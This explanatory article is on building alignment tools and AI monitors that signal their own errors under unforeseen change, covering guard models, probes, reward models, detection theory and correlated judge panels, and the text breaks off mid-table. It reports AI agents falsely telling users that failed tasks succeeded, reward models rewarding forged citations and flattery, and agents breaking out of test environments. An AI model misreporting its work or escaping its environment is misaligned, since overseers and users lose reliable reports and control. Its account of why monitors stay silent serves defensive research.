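# Designing alignment tools that fail loudly rather than silently under unmodeled change

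## What failing loudly and failing silently mean

Nobody can read everything that a widely used AI system writes or does, so developers train, judge and monitor AI systems partly with other learned programs, called alignment tools. These tools learn from past data, and eventually they encounter an unmodeled change, which is a difference between that data and the current situation that their builders did not account for. A tool fails loudly if, when it is wrong or about to be wrong, it gives a signal that a person or another program acts on. It fails silently if its wrong answers look as confident as its right ones.

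*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of silent failure involving a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. A user asks an assistant for a workout playlist. The assistant calls a software function that creates playlists, gets an error message back, and tells the user the playlist is ready. A guard model, a classifier that scores how unsafe a conversation is, then checks the exchange. Every function call in its training data had succeeded and was labeled "safe", so it passes this one too, and the operator gets no alert that the playlist doesn't exist. Guard models in the benchmark missed nearly all conversations of this type.

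In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined thousands of simulated customer-service sessions run by AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of the failed airline sessions and 47% of the failed retail sessions, for instance by confirming a refund that was not in the database. Language models that judged the transcripts were only somewhat better than chance at identifying these sessions.

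### Five tools

A reward model takes a request and a response and returns a single score, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers train language models to maximise that score. If the human raters never compared forged citations with real ones, the reward model may score a forged bibliography as highly as a genuine one. Training then produces more forgeries while the average score keeps rising.

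A probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. It returns a probability that, for example, the model is deceiving the user. A probe trained on blunt lies might return 2% during a carefully worded half-truth, the same as for honest text.

Monitors judge a model's behavior from the outside. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors built from language models. The monitor receives a task request with the model's response or a record of its actions, and judges whether the model misbehaved. Guard models are also monitors. When a monitor fails silently, it passes a bad case with a low suspicion score, and that pass looks like any other.

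An anomaly detector measures how far a conversation, or the activations that go with it, is from the training data. It does not judge harm. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and familiar ones are called in-distribution. The playlist conversation should score high, since no function call in the training data failed. But most of its text is ordinary chat about songs, and a detector that responds mainly to that text will give it an ordinary score.

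A learned world model takes the current state of an environment and a proposed action, and predicts what happens next, so that a planning program can compare actions before trying them. Suppose a warehouse robot's model was trained only on data from dry floors. On a wet floor, the model still predicts that the robot will stop within half a metre and gives no warning that this distance is a guess, so the planner sends the robot towards the shelf at full speed.

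### What changes, and what a tool can register

Suppose users of the playlist assistant begin to write in Swahili. The mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same, so a harmless request is still harmless. This is covariate shift. If the operator instead bans songs with explicit lyrics, the conversations look the same as before, but some that were acceptable no longer are. This is concept shift, a change in the right answer for an input, and a tool that sees only the inputs may have no way to detect it. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), concept shift is the hardest case for any system that learns from examples, because no such system can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Someone has to supply new labelled examples. Such a label is an external anchor, a check on correctness that does not come from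 the tool itself, as is a lookup in the playlist database.

Failed function calls fit neither description well. The old data contained none, so it is unclear what it would mean for their right answer to have changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state this problem mathematically. One common way to measure concept shift is to average |f_old(x) − f_new(x)|, the gap between the old right answer and the new one, over the new inputs x. If x never occurred in the old data, those data don't determine f_old(x), so the average can take almost any value. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs with old ones, mostly nearby ones, and compare the answers within each pair. This gives a definite number, but it requires labelled examples from before and after the change, and the nearest old case may be a poor guide to a very unusual new one.

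Much of the confusion about alarms comes from conflating three properties: the input is new, the tool is uncertain, and the tool is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a photograph of an airplane. The input is new, and the answer is bound to be wrong because neither label fits. Yet the classifier can be highly confident if the airplane happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs. By contrast, a blurred photograph of a small furry animal is a familiar kind of input that leaves the classifier uncertain, though its answer may well be correct.

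A tool can also handle a new input correctly. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and their guard model correctly flagged none of them. After they added an anomaly detector, the combination flagged 98.4%. Errors can also occur on familiar inputs. If raters consistently preferred flattery, a reward model trained on their choices will score flattery higher with full confidence, and no measure of novelty will detect the problem.

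Training on more cat and dog pictures will not remove the uncertainty caused by the blurred photograph. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from too little relevant evidence, and more data could reduce it. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would rise under unmodeled change, but it may not rise under misspecification, when none of the hypotheses a learner considers is true. The cat-and-dog classifier can only divide its belief between "cat" and "dog", so when an image shows neither, it can become very sure of one false option over the other.

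### "Fail-silent" in engineering

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers use "fail-silent" to mean nearly the opposite of failing silently in the sense used here. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fail-silent system as one that delivers no output when it fails, so a faulty component stops sending messages. This is desirable because the other components can notice the missing messages and no false value spreads. Fail-stop (or fail-halt) is a wider term that also covers a component whose output freezes at a constant value. A fail-safe system is one whose failures, to an acceptable extent, all have minor consequences, whatever form they take.

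In this older vocabulary, a failure is unsignaled when the service is wrong and no warning goes out. Machine-learning researchers call this failing silently, a usage that *Failing Loudly* popularised in 2019. The two vocabularies can give opposite descriptions of the same event. If a guard model abstains on a strange conversation, meaning that it withholds its verdict, and passes the case to a person, an engineer might call it fail-silent, while a machine-learning researcher would say that it failed loudly.

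### The parts of an alarm

Avižienis and colleagues also note that the mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of service. In a learned tool, this mechanism needs three parts. The first is a signal, a number that changes when something is wrong. The second is an alarm threshold, the score above which the alarm goes off, which builders usually set using harmless, familiar data. The third is a response from someone or something able to block an action, stop a run or investigate. If any of the three fails, the tool fails silently.

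The alarm failed in the playlist example because the lie did not raise the guard model's score. An alarm can also fail because of its threshold, even when the signal carries some information. Feng and colleagues also asked language models with only general training in following instructions to rate conversations from 0, for an extreme violation of a written set of rules, to 100, for full compliance. These models occasionally gave a harmless conversation a very low rating. To hold false alarms to 1%, the threshold had to be set below those ratings, where almost no other conversations fell. With five of the six models, the alarm caught 0.0% of the bad conversations in every test set, including the one with ordinary, familiar harm.

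Responses to warnings fail in more mundane ways. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) passes warnings from activation probes to a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and then human responders, and a warning can get lost at any of these hand-overs. Earlier that year, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, weeks before the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

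### Signals and scores

Three signals recur in research on these tools. The first is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the outputs of several models trained for the same task. If five guard models score a conversation 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the spread is a reason to look closer. If all five return 0.02 for the playlist lie, they have made the same error, so agreement among the models does not show that they are right.

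Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from four equally likely words. "Once upon a time" has a much lower perplexity than the same words in reverse order.

Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a point from the centre of the training data, measured relative to the spread in each direction. If training conversations run to 300 words, give or take 100, a 500-word conversation lies two units from the centre. If code symbols make up 2% of the characters in those conversations, give or take 1 percentage point, a conversation with 12% code symbols lies ten units out and should look much stranger than the 500-word one. In general, the distance is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the training data and the matrix Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together.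 For language models, x is usually a list of activations rather than readable features such as word count.

To grade a detector, researchers compare its flags with known answers. Recall is the share of real failures that it flags, so a detector that flags 45 out of 100 bad conversations has a recall of 45%. (*AutoMonitor-Bench* reports the complement, the miss rate.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so 10 out of 1,000 is a rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases.

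AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two bad conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The detector correctly orders three of the four pairs of one bad and one harmless conversation, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used Mahalanobis distance to pick out dogs, they got an AUROC of 0.537.

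### The arithmetic of rare failures

None of these three scores depends on how common failures are, but the number of false alarms a reviewer has to read for each true one does. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are bad, a detector with a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, close to the best average that Feng and colleagues reached, raises 45 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations). A reviewer then has to open about 223 flagged conversations, on average, to find a bad one.

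| Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 45% | 0.01% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

Perfect recall barely helps the reviewer, but cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold helps enormously, though the detector still misses 55 bad conversations. The last column shows the detector's precision, which is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of bad cases, r the recall and f the false positive rate. When p is tiny, the term with f dominates the denominator. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same problem for rule-breaking material online. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false.

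A detector with good nominal scores can still give mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare, and expecting otherwise is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) corrects for this by computing precision as if 8% of cases were bad. Even at that generous rate, no model in its tests combined a precision of 70% with a miss rate of 25% or less. Most test sets contain an even larger share of bad cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in eleven evaluations of such detectors. One of the paper's own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

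A rate of 100 in a million is plausible. The trade site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of runs, and that staff deliberately testing the system triggered many of them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem applies to every tool that meets its assumptions, including tools nobody has built yet. It can establish that a certain change is undetectable from inputs alone, which no number of failed experiments could do. But often nobody knows whether a real guard model meets those assumptions.

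Controlled experiments can measure how often a particular tool misses failures, because the experimenter knows the right answers. It is harder to ensure that the change is new to the tool. Commercial guard models learn from vast safety datasets, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a deliberately narrow set and tested them on the failures they had left out. Even so, the experimenter chooses the changes, which makes them a little less unforeseen than the ones that cause trouble in use.

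Records from systems in use contain changes that nobody chose, but they usually lack a count of the misses. OpenAI says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but that comparison leaves out any interaction that both the monitor and the employees missed. The company also says that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level in five months, but the record would look the same if the monitor had missed serious misbehaviour.

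## Theory: why a tool may be unable to tell that it is wrong

Some tools fail silently because their builders gave them too little data or chose a bad threshold. Other silent failures could persist even in a larger, better-tuned version of the same tool, because it never receives the information needed to raise an alarm. Four theoretical arguments about such failures are relevant to alignment tools. They concern Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are all false, detectors trained only on familiar data, classifiers whose uncertainty is also used to measure novelty, and panels of judges that share an error. The assumptions behind these arguments matter as much as the conclusions, because a builder who can break one of them may be able to restore the alarm.

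### Certainty about a false hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. When data arrive, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. Under misspecification, no hypothesis in the set is true, so all of this probability goes to false ones.

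A learner starts with even odds on two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8. The true probability is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, to one in favour of 0.8. The learner now expects tails on 20% of tosses, when the real figure is 40%. More tosses at the same rate of heads make it more confident in the wrong hypothesis. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are 4²⁰⁰ to one, a number with 121 digits.

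Those odds are overwhelming evidence against 0.2, but they are not evidence that 0.8 is true. The learner comes to favor the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. For a coin with true probability p and a hypothesis q, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). That comes to 0.105 for the hypothesis 0.8 and 0.382 for 0.2. The logarithm of the odds grows by the difference, an average of 0.277 per toss, regardless of how large the smaller divergence is. If the two hypotheses were 0.01 and 0.02, the same 60 heads would leave the learner almost certain of 0.02, at odds of nearly 10¹⁸ to one.

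The certainty can even be arbitrary. A fair coin's probability of heads is equally far from 0.2 and 0.8. Yet 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, favors 0.8 over 0.2 by about a million to one. With 45 heads, the same odds favor 0.2.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior narrows around the parameter value nearest to the truth in KL divergence. When the model is correct and the sample is large, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. A misspecified model loses this property, and more data generally do not restore it, because Bayes' rule sets the interval's width from the variability the model implies, which may differ from that of the data.

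Sometimes the learner doesn't even reach the nearest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which about half of the points lay exactly at (0, 0) and the rest were noise around the line y = 0. Their learner chose among models of increasing complexity, such as polynomial curves up to degree 50, and wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. The line y = 0 was both the nearest hypothesis and the best predictor, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models, and the predictions were poor. When the learner received only the noisy points, for which its assumption held, it predicted very well.

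This is a problem for alignment tools because standard measures of epistemic uncertainty have the same blind spot. In the coin case, the posterior has collapsed onto 0.8, so there is hardly any spread among hypotheses left to measure. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks also measure spread within one class of models. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) points out that this leaves out the distance between the whole class and the truth. It gives the example of a self-driving car at a fork in the road. If the car's model can describe the right direction only with a single bell curve, the curve peaks between the two lanes, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty gives no warning.

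The coin error shows up in a check that doesn't assume one of the two hypotheses is true. If heads had probability 0.8, then 100 tosses would give 80 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Sixty heads is five standard deviations below that average, and a count that low would occur about four times in a million. Bayes' rule only compares 0.8 with 0.2, and it favors 0.8 because 60 heads is ten standard deviations above the average for 0.2.

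The check requires observing how the coin lands. For a reward model, that means collecting fresh human ratings to compare with its scores. The check also needs the right statistic. A trick coin that always repeats four heads and a tail would give exactly 80 heads in 100 tosses, so it would pass a check that only counts heads, even though its tosses are not independent.

Builders can also change the learner. If the set of hypotheses included 0.6, the same 100 tosses would favour it over 0.8 by about 35,000 to one. But someone has to think of including it, and Kato and colleagues note that the best hypothesis is harder to find in a larger set. Grünwald and van Ommen instead raise the probability of the data to a power below 1, which their method chooses from the data (about 0.4 in one of their examples). This worked well in their simulations. For the coin, a fixed power of 0.1 would reduce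 the trillion-to-one odds to 16 to one, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses they would be back at a trillion to one.

### Learning what is unfamiliar from familiar data

An anomaly detector's job seems easier, since it only has to tell familiar inputs from new ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked under what conditions any algorithm can learn to do that.

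In this setting, the training examples come from a distribution D_in and carry labels from 1 to K. At test time, a share α of the inputs comes from another distribution, D_out. The learner gets no samples from D_out and isn't given α. It must label inputs from D_in correctly and assign inputs from D_out to an extra class, K + 1. D_in, D_out and α together form a domain. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of domains and a set of classifiers if some algorithm, given enough training data from D_in, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error achievable within that set. It must do so for every domain in the collection, at a rate that doesn't depend on the domain.

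Fang and colleagues found a condition that has to hold for this to be possible. Write R_in(h) for the error of a classifier h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) for its error on new ones. Then, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

min [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

where each minimum runs over all classifiers in the set (strictly, it is an infimum). On the right-hand side, one classifier can handle the familiar inputs and a different one the new inputs. On the left, a single classifier has to do both jobs. The condition therefore rules out any trade-off between them.

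Overlap creates such a trade-off. For example, 20% of familiar conversations and 50% of new ones might consist of the same short text, a bare confirmation that the playlist is ready. A detector must treat every copy of this text the same way. If it accepts the text, it misses half of the new conversations, for an overall error of 0.5α, where α is the share of conversations that are new. If it flags the text, it wrongly flags 20% of the familiar conversations, for an error of 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when α is below 2/7, and flagging is better above that. Familiar data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can determine from them which choice is better.

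OOD detection is therefore unlearnable over the collection of all possible domains, for any set of classifiers that offers more than one way to divide inputs into familiar and new. Removing the overlap doesn't make it learnable in general. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can split into two groups in every possible way, and it is finite for neural networks of fixed size with suitable activation functions. Fang and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension isn't enough for OOD detection, even without overlap. Their proof assumes that for every input some classifier in the set would flag it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept. They also proved matching impossibility results for AUROC, so the problem doesn't come from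 having to choose a threshold.

Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection can be learned. A sufficiently rich set of classifiers can succeed if the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar inputs never overlap with new ones. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single classifier comes close to the best both on the familiar data and against every new distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

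*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability, as the paper defines it, requires a sample size fixed in advance that suffices for every domain in the collection. Non-uniform learnability still requires the algorithm to stop and give a good answer, but the amount of data it needs may vary between domains, with no upper limit across the collection.

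Even this isn't always attainable when familiar and new inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses classifiers that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A learner can't identify the excluded number from a finite sample, so to be cautious it would have to flag every number it hasn't seen, including almost all familiar inputs. These classifiers have a VC dimension of 1, so the example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever a perfect classifier exists. For non-overlapping domains in general, every learning rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some domain, where α is the share of inputs that are new. If α is 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting everything.

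The positive results need further assumptions:

| What holds for familiar and new inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
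| No overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes (two or more dimensions) | Not in general | Not in general |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | Not in general |

In the case with a gap, where no new input lies within a distance τ of the familiar region, the detector simply accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts a new input. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as examples accumulate and the accepted areas fill the familiar region.

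The number of examples this requires grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Covering a square of side 1 takes at least 32 discs of radius 0.1, while covering a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 takes at least 3.9 billion balls of that radius. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, though real conversations may occupy only a small part of that space.

The builder also has to know τ beforehand, which is awkward for unmodeled change because knowing that every new input will lie at least a certain distance away means already knowing something about the change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and popular benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. But *MOOD* (2026), which tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, found that every detector built without examples of the new data had a median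 AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings.

### Uncertain about the label, or new to the classifier?

Many detectors reuse a classifier trained for another purpose and treat its uncertainty, or an input's position among its internal features, as a sign that the input is new. Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the airplane and the cat-and-dog classifier, think this approach is fundamentally mistaken, because a classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about new ones.

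They tested both cases with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Many of its images show several objects, so more than one label fits. The networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, and the AUROC for telling them apart from new images was only about 0.6. The networks were as certain about a set of new striped textures as about familiar images, and detection was near chance. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the new ones.

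The results were worse for language. Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. Over 95% of examples from one new dataset and over 92% from another passed the same kind of threshold. Not all of these are silent failures, however. The first dataset, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three labels, so many of the model's confident answers there may well have been correct.

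Detectors that rely on a network's internal features can also fail, because nothing in training pushes a network to learn distinctions that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues tested this by training a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new images, an advantage that no real detector has. The classifier stands in for the best possible detector, though a more flexible one might do better. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult dataset stayed below 0.95. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they give weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the features that best separated a particular new dataset from ImageNet, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped with one new dataset hurt with others, so a builder would have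 to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

The strongest part of the paper is its objection to the obvious remedy, epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but an airplane is as foreign to a classifier trained on a million cats and dogs as to one trained on a hundred. In an experiment with three classes of images, using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images worked less well with more training data from the familiar classes, and its performance approached that of a single model with no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

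Adding a class for "anything else" helped only when its examples resembled the new inputs that came later. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A tool also can't reliably recognise new inputs from a model of how probable each input is. Suppose familiar numbers centre on 0 and new ones on 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, so a detector based on it treats them as equally suspicious. But −2 is about 400 times more probable under the familiar distribution than under the new one. The detector would do better with an inaccurate model centred far below 0, because that model would rate −2 as more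 probable than 2.

Some of the poor scores reflect bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which responds directly to Li and colleagues, found a benchmark whose supposedly new images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cleaned 11 popular sets of new images, and the average share that detectors missed fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. Neither result removes the underlying problem. The first paper reports the same gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to new data. On the second paper's own benchmark, every combination of network and detector missed at least 64.4% of the new images.

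A better reply is that the tool should detect unreliable predictions, whether or not the input is new. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats mistakes on familiar inputs and inputs from outside the known classes as parts of one problem, since users need to know which predictions to distrust. For that purpose, some of the confusion that Li and colleagues describe is harmless. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and found that their low-confidence mistakes on familiar images received scores much like those of new images. These low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of all mistakes on familiar images. A novelty detector should separate the two groups, but an alarm for unreliable answers should flag both.

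This reply is persuasive for errors made with low confidence, but it does not address the striped textures or the airplane, where the classifier is confident and wrong. Those are the cases in which a tool fails silently, and broader training makes them rarer. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that detectors using richer internal representations performed better across training methods. High accuracy on familiar images did not reliably come with good detection.

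### Two worlds with the same inputs

All of these detectors can use a change in the input. Pure concept shift leaves the input unchanged, and a short argument shows that no detector can then succeed without labels.

In two possible worlds, the playlist assistant's users write exactly the same mix of conversations. The operator still allows songs with explicit lyrics in world A but has banned them in world B, without changing anything that the guard model receives. Every score, activation and distance that the guard model computes depends only on the conversation, so each has the same distribution in both worlds. An alarm that goes off in 1% of cases in world A must also go off in 1% of cases in world B. Its recall for the change therefore equals its false positive rate, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Better features or a larger ensemble can't help, because they are computed from the same conversations.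 The same restriction applies in the setting of Fang and colleagues, where the learner observes inputs but not labels at test time.

Labels can show that the right answers have changed, and a small number can be enough. If the ban changes the right answer for 5% of conversations, a person who checks 59 randomly chosen conversations against the new rule has a 95% chance of encountering at least one changed case. If the ban affects one conversation in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks. A builder who suspects which conversations are affected can find a changed case with far fewer checks by starting with those.

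The argument also holds only if the inputs stay exactly the same, and they may not for long. Users who run into the ban may complain or rephrase their requests, and those reactions are new inputs. An operator can also include the current rules in the guard model's input, so that a rule change shows up there, although the guard model still has to apply the new rule correctly.

### When a panel of judges shares an error

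Builders often hope that several models will expose errors that a single one would hide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement within such a panel can measure. Each of J judges, which may be reward models or language models, scores a response. After calibration to a common scale, the score of each judge is the true quality of the response, plus a fixed offset for the request, plus an error that depends on the response. In the simplest case, the judges have the same offset, every error has variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ. Then

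- the error variance of the panel's mean score is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J);
- the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ². Error that the judges do not share shows up mostly as disagreement, and averaging reduces it. Shared error stays in the mean and produces no disagreement. For five judges with an error variance of 1, the formulas give:

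| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

The panel with an error correlation of 0.8 has over four times the error variance of the panel with independent errors, but only a fifth of the disagreement. An operator who sends only disputed responses to a human reviewer would therefore see few of the correlated panel's mistakes.

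This comparison holds σ² fixed. If some requests are harder, so that σ² rises while the correlation stays the same, disagreement and error rise together, and disagreement is a useful warning. But we can't tell from the scores alone which of the two is happening.

Afrin and Shihab prove this with another pair of worlds. Suppose all five judges give a forged bibliography 8 out of 10. In one world it deserves an 8 and the judges are right. In the other it deserves a 2 and every judge overrates it by 6 points. The scores are the same in both worlds, so nothing computed from them can tell the worlds apart. In general, one can add any function h of the request and response to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score. The function must average zero over the possible responses to a request, so if the judges overrate forgeries in the second world, they must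 underrate something else. The shared error is therefore unidentifiable without outside evidence or further assumptions.

Optimisation makes shared error more harmful. When a system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score, it tends to select responses that the panel overrates. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected overrating of the selected response is at most √(2v ln K) plus the average offset, where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. With 32 responses and normal errors, this limit is 1.18 for the panel with independent errors and 2.41 for the one with a correlation of 0.8. These limits are loose, since average overrating never exceeded 56% of the limit in Afrin and Shihab's simulations.

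An external anchor can expose the panel's shared error, but a single imperfect one can mislead. If an outside judge underrates a good response, all five panel members appear to overrate it together. The judge's noise therefore looks exactly like shared error, while the measured disagreement among the panel members doesn't change. With two anchors, one can measure the panel's errors against each and compute the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' noise cancels out of this covariance if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the panel's. That is most plausible for anchors of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

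Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models. A panel of four, from three model families, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Going from one judge to four cut the overrating of the selected response from 1.19 to 0.80 with one text generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another, in standardised units. The quality lost by not picking the best of the 32 candidates fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures use a single outside model to measure quality. By the paper's argument, noise in that model would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, so 1.5 may be too low.

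A second audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. The generator was weak, with a correct answer among its 32 attempts for only 41% of the problems. Selecting answers by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference too small to be conclusive with 120 problems. The full panel had a small but statistically clear advantage over the average single judge, and it overrated its selections less. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores clearly beat the plain mean.

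Afrin and Shihab also derived a formula that turns measurements from two anchors into a guaranteed limit on the error of the selected response. On the mathematics problems, the limit was valid but too loose to exclude anything. They had 80 pairs of responses and estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Open-ended requests, which have no exact check, are harder still. Two outside judges from different model families, each a candidate anchor, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where responses that one judge rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other.

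## Theory: learners proved to refuse or ask for help

Some learners are proved to either answer correctly or signal a problem by refusing or asking for help. These proofs don't contradict the impossibility results, because each one adds an assumption or relies on someone who can supply correct answers. For an alignment tool, the important details are what the proof assumes and how much work is required of whoever responds to the signals.

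### Answering only when all surviving hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a learner that may output "I don't know" but may not guess. It starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true, and receives inputs one at a time, possibly from an adversary. It sees the correct answer only after an "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is off by more than a tolerance ε, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen δ. The definition also limits the number of refusals, since otherwise a learner could succeed by never answering.

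The simplest algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on the next input, it outputs their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and discards every hypothesis that gave a different one. Each refusal removes at least one hypothesis, so with k hypotheses the algorithm refuses at most k − 1 times, provided the answers contain no noise. It never discards the true hypothesis, so every answer it gives is correct.

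Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another keeps the peace. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. Ten patrons allow 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner refuses at most 89 times, even though 1,024 different groups could turn up.

The guarantee no longer holds if the truth is not among the k hypotheses. Suppose there are three patrons, and so six hypotheses, but in fact nobody keeps the peace and a fight breaks out whenever Ann is there.

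| Who is in the bar | What the survivors predict | Output | What happens | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 a fight, 4 no fight | "I don't know" | Fight | Ann starts fights, and Bob or Carl stops them |
| Ann and Bob | 1 a fight, 1 no fight | "I don't know" | Fight | Ann starts fights, and Carl stops them |
| Ann and Carl | No fight | "No fight" | Fight | The same one |

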